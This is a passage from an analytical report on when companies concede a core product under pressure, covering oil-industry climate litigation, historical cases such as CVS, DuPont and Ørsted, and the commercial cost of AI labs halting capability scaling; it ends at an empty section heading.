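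### Three new directors at ExxonMobil

Campaigners' most famous victory over an oil company's management came in 2021, when the hedge fund Engine No. 1 persuaded ExxonMobil's shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the 12-member board. The fund owned only about 0.02 percent of the company. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest US asset managers, each voted for at least some of the fund's candidates.

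Engine No. 1 made a mainly financial case against ExxonMobil's board. The company had lost $22 billion in 2020, and the fund said that the board lacked experience in energy, had wasted money on poor projects and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. This was a good way to win votes from fund managers who had to think about returns, and many of them could support the new directors without wanting ExxonMobil to produce less.

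In January 2022 ExxonMobil set a target of net-zero emissions from its operations by 2050, which excludes emissions from the fuel it sells. It also increased its planned spending on low-carbon projects. But in 2024 it completed the purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, a large Texas oil producer, for about $60 billion. That December it said it would raise output from about 4.3 million barrels a day to 5.4 million by 2030. The planned increase was about as large as the cut BP had originally promised, roughly a million barrels a day.

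Three directors can't outvote nine, so this doesn't show that the three failed to do what they wanted. But Engine No. 1 had not asked for a production cut, and higher oil prices soon made growth attractive again. A campaign that wins by promising better returns has little argument against drilling when drilling offers those returns.

ExxonMobil was much less accommodating to shareholders who wanted it to cut emissions from its products. In January 2024 it sued the US investment firm Arjuna Capital and the Dutch activist shareholder group Follow This, which had filed a proposal asking it to cut emissions faster, including those of its customers. ExxonMobil argued that US securities rules allowed it to leave the proposal off the ballot. Companies normally ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, to confirm this, but ExxonMobil went straight to a federal court in Texas.

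Arjuna and Follow This withdrew their proposal within weeks, but ExxonMobil continued its lawsuit. The judge dismissed the claim against Follow This because his court had no jurisdiction over the group, then dismissed the rest of the case in June after Arjuna promised not to submit such a proposal again.

A similar proposal had won only about 10 percent of the vote in 2023, so ExxonMobil could have let shareholders reject this one. The lawsuit makes more sense as a warning to others, since a small investor who can afford to file a proposal may not be able to afford a federal case. CalPERS, the largest US public pension fund, voted against all 12 directors in protest at the lawsuit, but shareholders re-elected them by wide margins.

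### A Dutch court gives Shell a number

In 2018 Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, and several other groups sued Shell to force the production-related cuts that shareholders had been unable to win. In 2021 the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to reduce its emissions, including those of its customers, to 45 percent below 2019 levels by 2030.

The ruling came close to granting a core-product demand. If customers account for 90 percent of Shell's total emissions, eliminating all the others would achieve only 10 of the 45 percentage points. Customers' emissions would have to fall by about 39 percent to achieve the other 35. However, the court required Shell to achieve the cut in its own operations but only to make its best efforts on the rest. Shell could also sell more clean energy in place of oil, or stop reselling fuel that other companies had produced.

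Shell had to comply while it appealed, but in 2023 it still abandoned the planned decline in its oil output. In November 2024 an appeals court overturned the order. It agreed that Shell had a legal duty to reduce its emissions, but could not determine what percentage the law required of one company. It also doubted that an order on customers' emissions would do much good, because Shell could comply by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, and a competitor would sell it instead.

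The court order creates the same problem for Shell as conceding alone would. It binds only Shell, so Shell bears the full cost, and the climate gains less than Shell loses. The 1998 cigarette settlement largely avoided this problem by covering competitors too.

In *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026), Milieudefensie accuses Shell of contradicting itself by warning of energy shortages if it has to cut back while also claiming that other companies would supply the missing oil and gas. The two claims can both be partly true. Insurance Journal describes an argument that other producers could meet the demand, but at a higher cost to consumers. If prices rose, people would presumably buy somewhat less fuel, so a court order to cut back would have some effect on emissions.

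The Dutch Supreme Court heard the case in May 2026 and had not ruled by early December. It can check whether the lower court applied the law correctly and explained its reasoning, but won't consider new facts. It could also ask the European Union's top court for guidance or send the case back for another appeal. Milieudefensie expects a ruling in the first half of 2027, while Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, puts it in the second or third quarter.

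In April 2026 Milieudefensie began a second case, which targets production more directly. It asks the court to stop Shell from developing new oil and gas fields and to order step-by-step emissions cuts between 2030 and 2050. Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation* explains that these cuts would have to be absolute, and that Shell could not meet them by transferring assets in ways that leave global emissions unchanged. Shell also could not trade or transfer its rights in the new fields. These conditions are meant to prevent sales like Shell's in Texas. They would also make compliance far more expensive for Shell, since it could no longer recover its money from a buyer.

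### A better plan from TotalEnergies

A Paris court went less far in June 2026. French environmental groups and the city of Paris had asked it to make TotalEnergies stop expanding and start reducing production. They relied on a 2017 law that requires large companies to publish a "vigilance plan" listing the risks they pose to people and the environment and the steps they will take to address them.

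The court found that TotalEnergies had broken the law by leaving its customers' emissions out of the plan, and ordered the company to revise it. The court rejected the argument that the company could not control these emissions, since TotalEnergies chooses its investments and the kinds of energy it sells. But the court did not order it to cut production. Inside Climate News' *French Oil Major Failed to Fulfill ‘Vigilance’ Duty on Climate* reports that the company plans to increase output by about 3 percent a year.

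TotalEnergies said it noted "with satisfaction" the court's refusal to restrict its production, and that it would fill the gap in its plan with material from its existing sustainability report. So far the company has had to make only a procedural concession, which will cost it very little. The court will review the new plan in January 2027, and the campaigners say it could then order more specific measures.

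TotalEnergies also has a target of lowering the carbon intensity of its energy products by 25 percent between 2015 and 2030. It could meet this target while selling more oil. For example, suppose a company sells 100 units of energy, all from oil. If it raises its oil sales to 116 units and adds 39 units of wind power, its emissions rise by 16 percent, but its carbon intensity falls by 25 percent because it now sells 155 units of energy in all.

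Other European courts have been more cautious still. In May 2026 Germany's highest civil court refused to impose climate duties on the carmakers BMW and Mercedes-Benz. Chambers calls this the first final judgment on such duties by a European country's highest civil court.

### American cities and states ask for money

In the United States, cities, counties, states and Native American tribes have sued oil companies, mostly for money rather than emissions cuts. They argue that the companies misled the public about climate change and should help pay for the damage. Columbia Law School (2026) counted more than 30 pending cases in February 2026. The first cases date from 2017, and none has reached trial, according to Climate Solutions News.

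The companies and the plaintiffs have spent much of the litigation arguing over which court should hear the cases. The companies want federal courts, which have thrown out similar suits (Fortune, 2026), while the plaintiffs prefer state courts. Delay also helps the companies because plaintiffs have little chance to demand internal documents if a case never gets close to trial. Such documents did enormous damage to the cigarette companies.

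One case has reached the U.S. Supreme Court. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, in 2018 over the cost of adapting to wildfires, floods and other effects of a warmer climate. The Colorado Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead. The Colorado court said Boulder was seeking compensation and was not trying to regulate emissions, in a passage quoted by the Center for Climate Integrity, a group that supports the lawsuits.

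At the US Supreme Court on October 5, 2026, the companies argued that federal law preempts, or overrides, Boulder's claims. They relied on the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, and on a much broader argument that the structure of the Constitution prevents a state from applying its law to conduct elsewhere, even if that conduct causes harm in the state.

Several justices seemed doubtful about the broader argument. Elena Kagan said the suit appeared to follow the tobacco cases of the 1990s (Sanders, 2026, *The Supreme Court justices weren’t buying some of Big Oil’s arguments*). The companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, replied that the climate cases belonged to a "very different book". Chief Justice John Roberts also asked how the climate cases differed from other state lawsuits over harm that crosses state borders.

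The justices also questioned Boulder's case. Its lawyer said the case was about deception and not emissions. Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, reports that Brett Kavanaugh pointed to a "wall of precedents" limiting what states can do about pollution from elsewhere. Elena Kagan suggested that Boulder's theory of its injury did seem to depend on excessive emissions. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* also reports that justices were reluctant to call the suits unconstitutional but questioned whether they could succeed.

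The court must also decide whether it can hear the case yet, because it normally reviews only final judgments from state courts and Boulder's case is at an early stage. It had not ruled by early December, and the law firm Beveridge & Diamond expects a decision before July 2027. Only eight justices heard the arguments, so a tie is possible.

| Possible ruling | What would follow |
|---|---|
| The court has no jurisdiction yet | Boulder's case continues in Colorado, and the preemption question stays open |
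| The justices split 4–4 | The Colorado ruling stands, without settling the question for other states |
| The Clean Air Act overrides the claims | Boulder loses, and most similar cases probably fail |
| The Constitution itself bars them | The same, with possible effects on suits against other industries |
| Boulder wins on preemption | The case moves toward trial, where Boulder still has to prove its claims |

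Shanmugam acknowledged that the only harm to the oil companies so far was having to keep paying legal fees. Those fees are trivial for firms of this size. The companies are fighting so hard because dozens of governments are asking for billions of dollars.

### Sending the bill by statute

Some states have tried to make companies pay without a trial by passing "climate superfund" laws, named after the federal program that charges polluters for cleaning up toxic waste. Vermont passed the first in 2024, and New York followed that December. New York wanted to collect $75 billion from companies whose products caused more than a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions between 2000 and 2024. It would have spent the money on adapting to climate change.

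Two federal judges have blocked New York's climate superfund law. On August 31, 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes ruled for a group of 22 states led by West Virginia and for business groups including the American Petroleum Institute. *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* (Drugmand, 2026) explains that Sannes found the law would interfere in foreign affairs and would in effect regulate emissions, which the Clean Air Act leaves to the federal government. *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback* (Jones, 2026) reports that a second judge, Kevin Castel, ruled against New York on similar grounds on September 23, in a case brought by the federal government. New York could still appeal.

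Even if the law survived, it might not reduce oil sales. The amount a company owes depends on emissions up to 2024, so it would not change if the company produced or sold more or less oil now. This makes it similar to the fixed penalty in the tobacco example, rather than the charge on each pack that raised cigarette prices.

This also casts some doubt on the idea that the law regulates emissions. The best argument that it does is probably that if companies expect states to keep billing them for later years, they will treat the next bill as part of the cost of each barrel they sell today. Damages in a case like Boulder's could have the same effect.

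### Why oil is harder to sue than tobacco

A smoker with lung cancer usually knows which brand they smoked, and researchers can compare smokers with people who never smoked. Scientists can't observe what Boulder would be like without emissions, so they have to estimate the difference with climate models. Emissions from every company also mix in the atmosphere, and one company's share of the total is small. A Peruvian farmer sued the German utility RWE for only about half a percent of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake, to match RWE's share of historical emissions. A German court accepted in 2025 that a large emitter could be liable in principle, but dismissed the case because it considered the risk to the farmer's house too low.

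In a case about deception, the plaintiffs also have to show that the deception led people to burn more fuel. Suppose climate change has cost a county $500 million and one company's products caused 2 percent of the harm. The company would owe $10 million if it had to pay for all of its emissions, but only $2 million if it had to pay for just the fifth that resulted from deception. Stressing deception makes Boulder's case look more like the tobacco suits and less like an attempt to regulate pollution, but it could also reduce what Boulder can collect. The award would be far larger if a court held each company responsible for the whole harm.

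Cities can present the combined costs of many floods and fires, as the states did with smokers' medical bills, but they still have to divide the blame among companies, governments and drivers.

The economy's dependence on oil and gas is a more serious obstacle. If cigarettes disappeared tomorrow, smokers would suffer, but trucks would still run and houses would still have heat. Shell has used this difference in court, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the war on Iran in 2026 greatly heightened fears about energy supply. Milieudefensie's lawyer concluded instead that the crisis showed the danger of depending on oil and gas at all. That may well be true over twenty years, but a court order to cut supply quickly could still leave people paying more for fuel next winter.

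Dependence on fossil fuels also divides the states. All 50 settled with the cigarette companies, but in the New York case 22 went to court on the fossil fuel industry's side.

The federal government, which sued the cigarette companies in 1999, has also taken the oil companies' side. In 2025 it sued New York and Vermont over their climate superfund laws and tried to stop Hawaii and Michigan from suing oil companies. It told the Supreme Court that a victory for Boulder would allow every locality to sue almost anyone in the world over climate change.

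The government says that the Clean Air Act leaves no room for claims like Boulder's. But in February 2026, as JD Supra's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* describes, the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and it now says it has no authority to regulate them. If both positions prevail, neither the states nor the agency will be able to hold the companies to account under existing law, and only Congress could change that.

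The government's support for the companies depends partly on who is president. The Biden administration urged the Supreme Court to turn down earlier appeals by the companies in these cases. A future administration could change sides again, but it could not undo a Supreme Court ruling that federal law bars the suits.

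## Have companies ever given up a core product without being forced?

Cigarettes and oil may be misleading examples, because both are famous partly for the companies' refusal to give in. When a company concedes quickly, the campaign ends, and few people write histories of short campaigns. Suppose 50 campaigns ask companies to drop a core product, 30 win within a year, and 20 drag on for decades without winning. A historian who studies only the long campaigns will find no successes, although 60 percent of the campaigns won. Companies that conceded and then went out of business are even easier to miss.

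A large part of California's pharmacy trade gave up cigarettes voluntarily, and hardly anyone noticed. For *Why California retailers stop selling tobacco products*, researchers telephoned 1,447 pharmacies in 27 counties and found only one that had stopped selling tobacco in the previous seven years. Most independent pharmacies had stopped before then, and most chains were still selling it.

The five cases below have the opposite bias. People remember four of them because the company gave something up, and one because of what happened to the company afterwards.

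### CVS and cigarettes

In February 2014 CVS, the largest US drugstore chain by sales, announced that it would stop selling tobacco in its 7,600 stores. It expected to lose about $2 billion in revenue a year, or 17 cents per share (The Shelby Report, *CVS to stop selling tobacco products at all locations*, 2014). About $500 million of that was from other things smokers bought on the same trip (Chain Store Age, *CVS will cease tobacco sales in October*). The expected loss was 1.6 percent of CVS's 2013 revenue of about $127 billion, and the company said it had found ways to make up the lost profit.

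Medical groups had pressed pharmacies for years to stop selling tobacco. The American Pharmacists Association had called for this in 2010, and San Francisco and Boston had banned pharmacies from selling it. But no national ban was expected, and CVS's main reason for stopping seems to have been commercial. It wanted to become a health-care company, with clinics and programs for managing chronic disease. In *CVS Caremark Quits for Good* (2014), the company asked how it could counsel patients with high blood pressure and then sell them cigarettes.

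CVS stopped selling tobacco a month earlier than planned and changed its name to CVS Health. It admitted that most smokers would probably buy their cigarettes somewhere else. Competitors such as Walgreens kept selling them, according to Medical Xpress' *US pharmacy giant CVS ends tobacco sales* (2014).

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply, which earned it $600 million a year. That was only 2 percent of its sales, according to Brigitte Smith's 1998 study of the ethics of the company's strategy.

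In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a threat to health, then spent more than a decade arguing that the research fell short.

Consumers moved faster, and many stopped buying aerosols. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would take CFCs out of its sprays, and other brands followed. The US government banned most aerosol uses in 1978. DuPont lost about a third of its CFC business, and the industry was left with far more factory capacity than it needed. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) found in *There's Money in the Air* that CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. The campaign had helped make CFCs less valuable to DuPont, though it hadn't persuaded the company to give them up.

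DuPont's chemists had identified possible replacements for CFCs by the late 1970s, but the company expected to charge five to ten times as much for those that were safe enough to sell. No refrigerator manufacturer would pay that while CFCs were legal, so DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s.

A ban would change this. In an invented example, a $600 refrigerator contains $3 worth of CFCs. A replacement at eight times the price adds $21, or 3.5 percent. A manufacturer won't take on that cost if its competitors don't, but it can pass most of the cost on to buyers if every competitor has to pay it too.

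British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont's managers expected strict US regulation to follow, and a US-only rule would have shifted business to European producers, as the aerosol ban had. In 1986 the company came out in favor of international limits. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required a 50 percent cut in CFC production by about 2000.

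In early March 1988, after three senators had reminded DuPont of its old promise, the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, still said the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. A scientific panel then reported that ozone was already thinning over parts of the United States and Europe. Three weeks after Heckert's statement, DuPont announced a complete phase-out, which the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* called a dramatic reversal.

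A DuPont executive told Congress that "not one time that week did anyone discuss" the effect on the company's finances. Maxwell and Briscoe's history suggests that no one needed to, because managers had concluded by 1986 that the replacements could be more profitable than CFCs. DuPont's spending fits this explanation. Brigitte Smith found that DuPont's research spending on replacements reached the company's normal level only after the treaty had guaranteed a market for them. By 1993, DuPont had invested more than $500 million in them.

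The phase-out happened, but slowly. DuPont had cut its production of CFCs for sale by 75 percent since 1986, but it was still making them in 1995, which it said was at the US government's request. The replacements also earned less than DuPont had hoped. Electronics manufacturers, who had bought the most profitable of the remaining CFCs, found they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or skip the cleaning.

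### SeaWorld's last generation of orcas

SeaWorld's trouble began with *Blackfish*, a 2013 documentary about an orca that had killed a trainer. In August 2014 the company's shares fell by about a third in one day, after it said publicity about a proposed California law on captive orcas had hurt attendance. In October 2015 a state commission approved bigger tanks at its San Diego park on condition that the company stop breeding orcas there. SeaWorld challenged that condition in court, but in March 2016 it announced it would end orca breeding at all its parks. California banned orca breeding later that year.

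SeaWorld doesn't report how much of its revenue comes from orcas. The orcas lived at only three of its dozen or so parks, but they were the company's emblem. SeaWorld also had roller coasters, dolphins and sea lions, and it began to emphasize its work rescuing wild animals.

The company kept the orcas it already had, and some could live for decades. As with the British tobacco ban, exempting the current generation postponed most of the cost. After the concession, attendance still fell from about 22 million in 2016 to 20.8 million in 2017, then recovered to 22.6 million in 2018.

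### An oil company that became a wind company

The Danish energy company Ørsted is the strongest example of a company giving up a core product. In 2008, when it was called DONG Energy, it made about 40 percent of its operating profit from oil and gas production and another 25 percent from coal power, according to the Danish Energy Agency and State of Green's *From black to green* (2021). Renewable energy provided less than 10 percent.

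Ørsted announced in 2009 that it would shift its heat and power production from 85 percent fossil fuels to 85 percent renewables by 2040, and it reached that target in 2019. It sold its oil and gas fields to Ineos in 2017. By 2018 it had cut its coal use by 81 percent from the 2006 level, and Columbia University (2019) interviewed its head of strategy about how it did so. It closed its last coal-fired station in 2024. Ørsted's *History and transformation* puts the renewable share of its energy generation at 99 percent in 2025.

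Local protest helped stop a coal-fired power station that the company was planning at Greifswald, in Germany, after it had spent 1 billion kroner of a planned 20 billion. But the Danish state owned 73 percent of the company in 2008 and had just set itself a long-term goal of using no fossil fuels. The European Union was also making its renewable-energy targets binding. No one passed a law ordering the company out of oil, but the state could require that as majority owner.

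Governments also made wind power profitable. Offshore wind power cost €160 to €290 per megawatt-hour when the plan began, and Anders Eldrup, the chief executive at the time, has said that most of the investment went there because Denmark and the UK had favorable rules. *From black to green* is partly the work of a Danish government agency, so it may present Danish policy too favorably. Still, it's hard to see how the company could have built so much at those prices without support.

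The fuel market also gave the company a reason to change. After gas prices fell in 2012 and rating agencies downgraded the company, management decided to expand in renewables and eventually leave fossil fuels. In 2022, by contrast, fuel prices gave BP a reason to keep producing oil and gas.

Ørsted could reuse much of what it had. It converted several power stations to burn wood and other biomass, and many of its coal engineers moved to offshore wind. It couldn't convert its oil fields to wind farms, but it could sell them to a buyer that could keep pumping oil, as with Shell's Texas fields.

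Very few companies have followed. In 2020 Quigley and colleagues could cite only one fossil-fuel company, a mid-sized one, that had switched completely.

### Smith & Wesson and its customers

Smith & Wesson earned most of its money from handguns, but no one asked it to stop making them. In a deal announced by HUD (2000), the federal housing department, the company agreed in March 2000 with the Clinton administration and several state and local governments to put locks on all its guns, build "smart gun" technology into new designs, and restrict how dealers sold them. Many cities were already suing gun manufacturers, and according to the US Treasury Department, Clinton had said he could support a class action by the country's 3,200 public housing authorities.

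These demands were procedural and easy to meet. Smith & Wesson soon published its own reading of the agreement, in which most of the terms matched what it already did. The Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) called the deal a sham for that reason.

Gun owners took it much more seriously. The National Rifle Association condemned it as "a futile act of craven self-interest" in NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000), and many buyers boycotted the company. A spokesman said sales had fallen by roughly half, according to the Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet* (2001). HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits* puts the fall at 40 percent and says the company closed two factories.

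Smith & Wesson's British owner, which had paid over $100 million for the company in 1987, sold it in May 2001 for $15 million and the buyer's promise to take over a $30 million debt. The boycott doesn't explain all of that loss. The Los Angeles Times' *Start-Up Acquires Smith & Wesson* (2001) also attributes it to the continuing lawsuits, and ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported that other manufacturers were selling fewer guns too. The Bush administration then abandoned the agreement.

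Unlike most smokers, many gun owners were willing to boycott a product they used, and they did so to punish the company for giving in. They could easily switch to Sturm, Ruger, which also made handguns. If every manufacturer had signed, they would have had no one to switch to. A company that estimates only the cost of carrying out a concession can therefore badly underestimate the total cost, which includes lost sales.

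### Which explanation fits best?

| Company | Product's importance | Main pressure | Legal threat | What it could sell instead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVS | 1.6% of revenue | Medical groups | Local bans | Health services | Stopped in 2014 |
| DuPont | 2% of sales | Scientists, consumers, senators | Treaty and US law | Dearer replacements | Phased out from 1988 |
| SeaWorld | Unreported | Film, falling attendance | State restrictions | Rides, other animals | Stopped breeding, kept its orcas |
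| Ørsted | About 65% of operating profit | Local opposition, state owner | Climate targets | Subsidized wind power | Left oil, gas and coal |
| Smith & Wesson | Most of its business | Governments | Lawsuits | Nothing, but it could keep selling guns | Procedural deal, then a boycott |

The product's share of revenue explains why CVS found its decision easy, but not why Ørsted resisted less than ExxonMobil. It also doesn't explain DuPont's timing, because CFCs were a small part of the business both when DuPont was fighting regulation and when it changed sides.

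The companies in all five cases expected new laws to some degree. Philip Morris and Shell expected them too, but they fought. A company's response seems to depend on how the law will affect its other products. A ban on CFCs created a market for substitutes that DuPont knew how to make, while a carbon tax creates little demand for anything ExxonMobil would rather sell than oil.

Economists call an asset *specific* if it is worth much less in any other use. CVS's shelves are not specific, because they hold vitamins as easily as cigarettes. An oil field is highly specific, and so is the Marlboro name, which would be worth little on other products. But a company can sell a specific asset, as Ørsted did, or keep it for the rest of its life, as SeaWorld is doing with its orcas. DuPont's managers originally wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs. Specific assets probably have less effect on whether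 a company gives up a product than on how fast it does so and whether the product disappears or just changes hands.

A profitable substitute is a better explanation. All four companies that dropped something had another business to grow. But a substitute isn't enough by itself. Philip Morris International has several and still sells cigarettes, and BP planned to earn money from wind but never planned to leave oil.

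The difference may be that these two companies could sell both the old product and the new one. In the other cases, the old product had begun to get in the way of one the company expected to be worth more. DuPont couldn't sell the expensive replacements while customers could still buy CFCs. CVS found it awkward to offer medical advice next to a cigarette counter. SeaWorld's orca program was keeping people away from its roller coasters. Ørsted's case is less clear, because it sold wind and coal power side by side for years, but before its stock-market listing in 2016 it wanted investors to see it simply as a green company.

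### Are new technologies easier to stop?

Another explanation is how much society, rather than the company, depends on the product. Economies already depend on fossil fuels, but when opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops grew, most countries had little or none of either, so governments could limit them without taking away something people already used.

In Europe, nuclear power was mostly easier to give up where countries did not yet rely on it. Denmark had no nuclear power stations when its parliament ruled them out of its energy plans in 1985, after strong public opposition. Austria had built one, at Zwentendorf, but voters narrowly refused to let it open in 1978. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, but the country had come to rely on it, and six of its twelve reactors are still running. Germany closed reactors that had supplied more than a fifth of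 its electricity in 2010, but the phase-out took from 2000, when the government reached a deal with the utilities, until 2023.

Economics as well as protest slowed nuclear power. US utilities began canceling reactors in the mid-1970s largely because construction costs were soaring and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast.

GM crops show how short the opportunity to stop a product can be. The European Union approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004, and its farmers still grow very few. In the United States, opponents had about four years, as soybeans engineered to survive weedkiller went from 17 percent of the soybean area in 1997 to 68 percent in 2001.

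Governments made most of these decisions, so they are weak evidence of what companies will concede. The decisions of Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, are better evidence. In 1999 it promised not to market seeds engineered to produce sterile plants. In 2004 it shelved a GM wheat after many farmers warned that foreign buyers would reject their crop. No law required either decision, but neither product was on sale yet, and Monsanto never offered to stop selling the GM soybeans it already had on the market.

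CFCs are the main difficulty for this explanation. They were in almost every refrigerator in the rich world, yet industrial countries stopped making nearly all of them within about ten years of the treaty. Users barely noticed, because the replacements did the same job for a little more money. So entrenchment seems to matter mainly where users have no good substitute.

Giving up a product while it is new also limits society's losses more reliably than the company's. A country that refuses a technology it has never had loses nothing it already relies on, but a company whose investors value it for a product that isn't yet on sale could lose almost everything by giving that product up.

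### What five cases can support

Ørsted may be a counterexample to the claim that companies never give up a core product without being forced, but it is an imperfect one because its majority owner was a government that wanted less coal. CVS and DuPont are not counterexamples, since neither depended on the product it gave up.

Companies tend to give up an important product under pressure when keeping it gets in the way of selling something they expect to be worth more. Campaigners can help by driving customers away from the old product, as they did with aerosols. But in the two cases that changed a whole company or industry, Ørsted and CFCs, governments did much to make the alternative profitable.

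The five cases were chosen because their outcomes were already known, so they can suggest this claim but can't test it or show how often companies concede. Hindsight also makes the claim look stronger than it is, because a successful substitute looks as if it was always going to be profitable. BP's plans looked promising in 2020 too. A fair test would list every company that faced such a demand in a given year, estimate what its alternatives were worth at the time, and only then look up what it did.

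## Would halting capability scaling threaten what AI companies sell?

Outsiders can still estimate what a concession would cost AI companies before anyone knows the outcome. The demand is to halt *capability scaling*, which means making AI models more capable through more computing power, more data and better algorithms. It applies mainly to a few *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google.

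AI companies charge people and businesses to use models they have already trained. If scaling halted, they could keep selling those models but couldn't build more capable ones. Whether that threatens their core product depends on how long customers would keep paying for existing models and how much of a company's value comes from models it hasn't built yet.

### From test results to a halt

Campaigners ask AI companies for many things besides a halt. The table ranks seven common demands by what each would probably cost a company that agreed to it alone.

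| Demand | What the company gives up | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety-test results | Staff time, some bad publicity | Procedural |
| Admit outside auditors | Some secrecy, occasional delays | Procedural |
| Protect models from theft | Money, and some of its researchers' speed | Procedural |
| Delay or restrict releases | Part of its lead over competitors | In between |
| Promise to pause if safety measures fall behind | Nothing at first, then possibly as much as a halt | In between |
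| Cap the computing power used in training | Anything from nothing to most of its progress | In between |
| Stop making more capable models | The income investors expect from future models | Core product |

The middle rows could easily change places, since a very low cap on computing power would cost AI companies more than a promise to pause that never takes effect.

Anthropic's offers roughly match this order. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, whatever its competitors did. But he wanted to slow down only together with other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

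The extra cost of security is lower than its full price, because a stolen model is also a commercial loss and a company would pay for some protection anyway. Disclosure can cost even less. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

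Limits on release begin to affect sales. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investor note, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, at six to 12 months. At that rate, a company that holds back a finished model for three months while its competitors carry on loses 16 to 29 percent of its lead, after it has already paid to build the model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last of them well ahead of anything the company sold. A limit on release would delay the income from such models, but the company could still use them in its own research.

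The expected cost of a conditional pause commitment depends on how likely the company thinks a pause is. If a pause would cost the company 900 and it puts the chance of one at 2 percent, the commitment has an expected cost of 18. The expected cost is even lower if the company can rewrite the commitment before the condition is met.

### Why stopping alone is so expensive

Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Neon worked about as well as Anthropic's best models as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. A company that had stopped improving its models that autumn would have had to cut its prices or lose customers who cared about cost.

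OpenAI's revenue growth stalled even though the company kept releasing models. Revenue grew by 50 percent between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). But at the end of November it was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's own expectations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a report that partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model.

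OpenAI can't easily afford slower growth. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, so the company spent more than twice its revenue. Landymore gives a larger loss of $13.5 billion, presumably because the adjusted figure leaves out some costs. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate.

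Still, its revenue only stopped growing. Anthropic also struggled in the third quarter, when customers disliked several of its models, but its revenue rose by 45 percent, to $16.8 billion. These figures come from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. A likely explanation, from PitchBook, is that the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer than a lead on benchmarks. A business that has built its software around Claude won't replace Claude every time Google releases a cheaper model.

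So a company that stopped alone would probably keep most of its customers for some months and lose many over the next year or two. The evidence is indirect, because neither company stopped. Anthropic seems to expect something similar. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic says in the prospectus that it will lose to its competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

### What companies would save

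A freeze on AI capabilities would let companies keep selling their existing models, so it resembles a ban on new cigarette products more than a ban on all cigarettes. Philip Morris would have had no cigarettes to sell under a full ban. A ban on new products would have been much less serious, and the company might have welcomed it because it already had the leading brand.

The companies would also save a lot of money. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion. Its revenue for the period was probably about $16 billion, based on the $4.8 billion that Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives for the first quarter and the roughly $11.6 billion that Mowshowitz's growth figure implies for the second. Research and development therefore took around 60% of revenue.

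The share of spending that goes to computing power for research and training can be even higher at smaller companies. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), which uses estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reports that it was 58 percent at Z.ai, a Chinese developer, in the first half of 2025.

Much of this spending goes on trying to stay ahead of competitors who are spending for the same reason. A freeze that applied to every company would therefore save them all money, as the 1971 ban on broadcast commercials did for cigarette companies. They would still have to pay to fix faults, study safety and keep models up to date.

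Companies could also sell the computing power they no longer used for research. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry isn't buying enough of it to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI down through this kind of transfer. In its illustration, capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing power, and serving customers takes 51 percent.

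The weak point in this argument is that demand is growing so fast partly because the models keep getting better. A model that can work unattended for a day uses far more tokens than one that just answers questions. If models stopped improving, demand would probably keep rising for a while as businesses found more uses for them, but nobody knows for how long.

### An invented AI company

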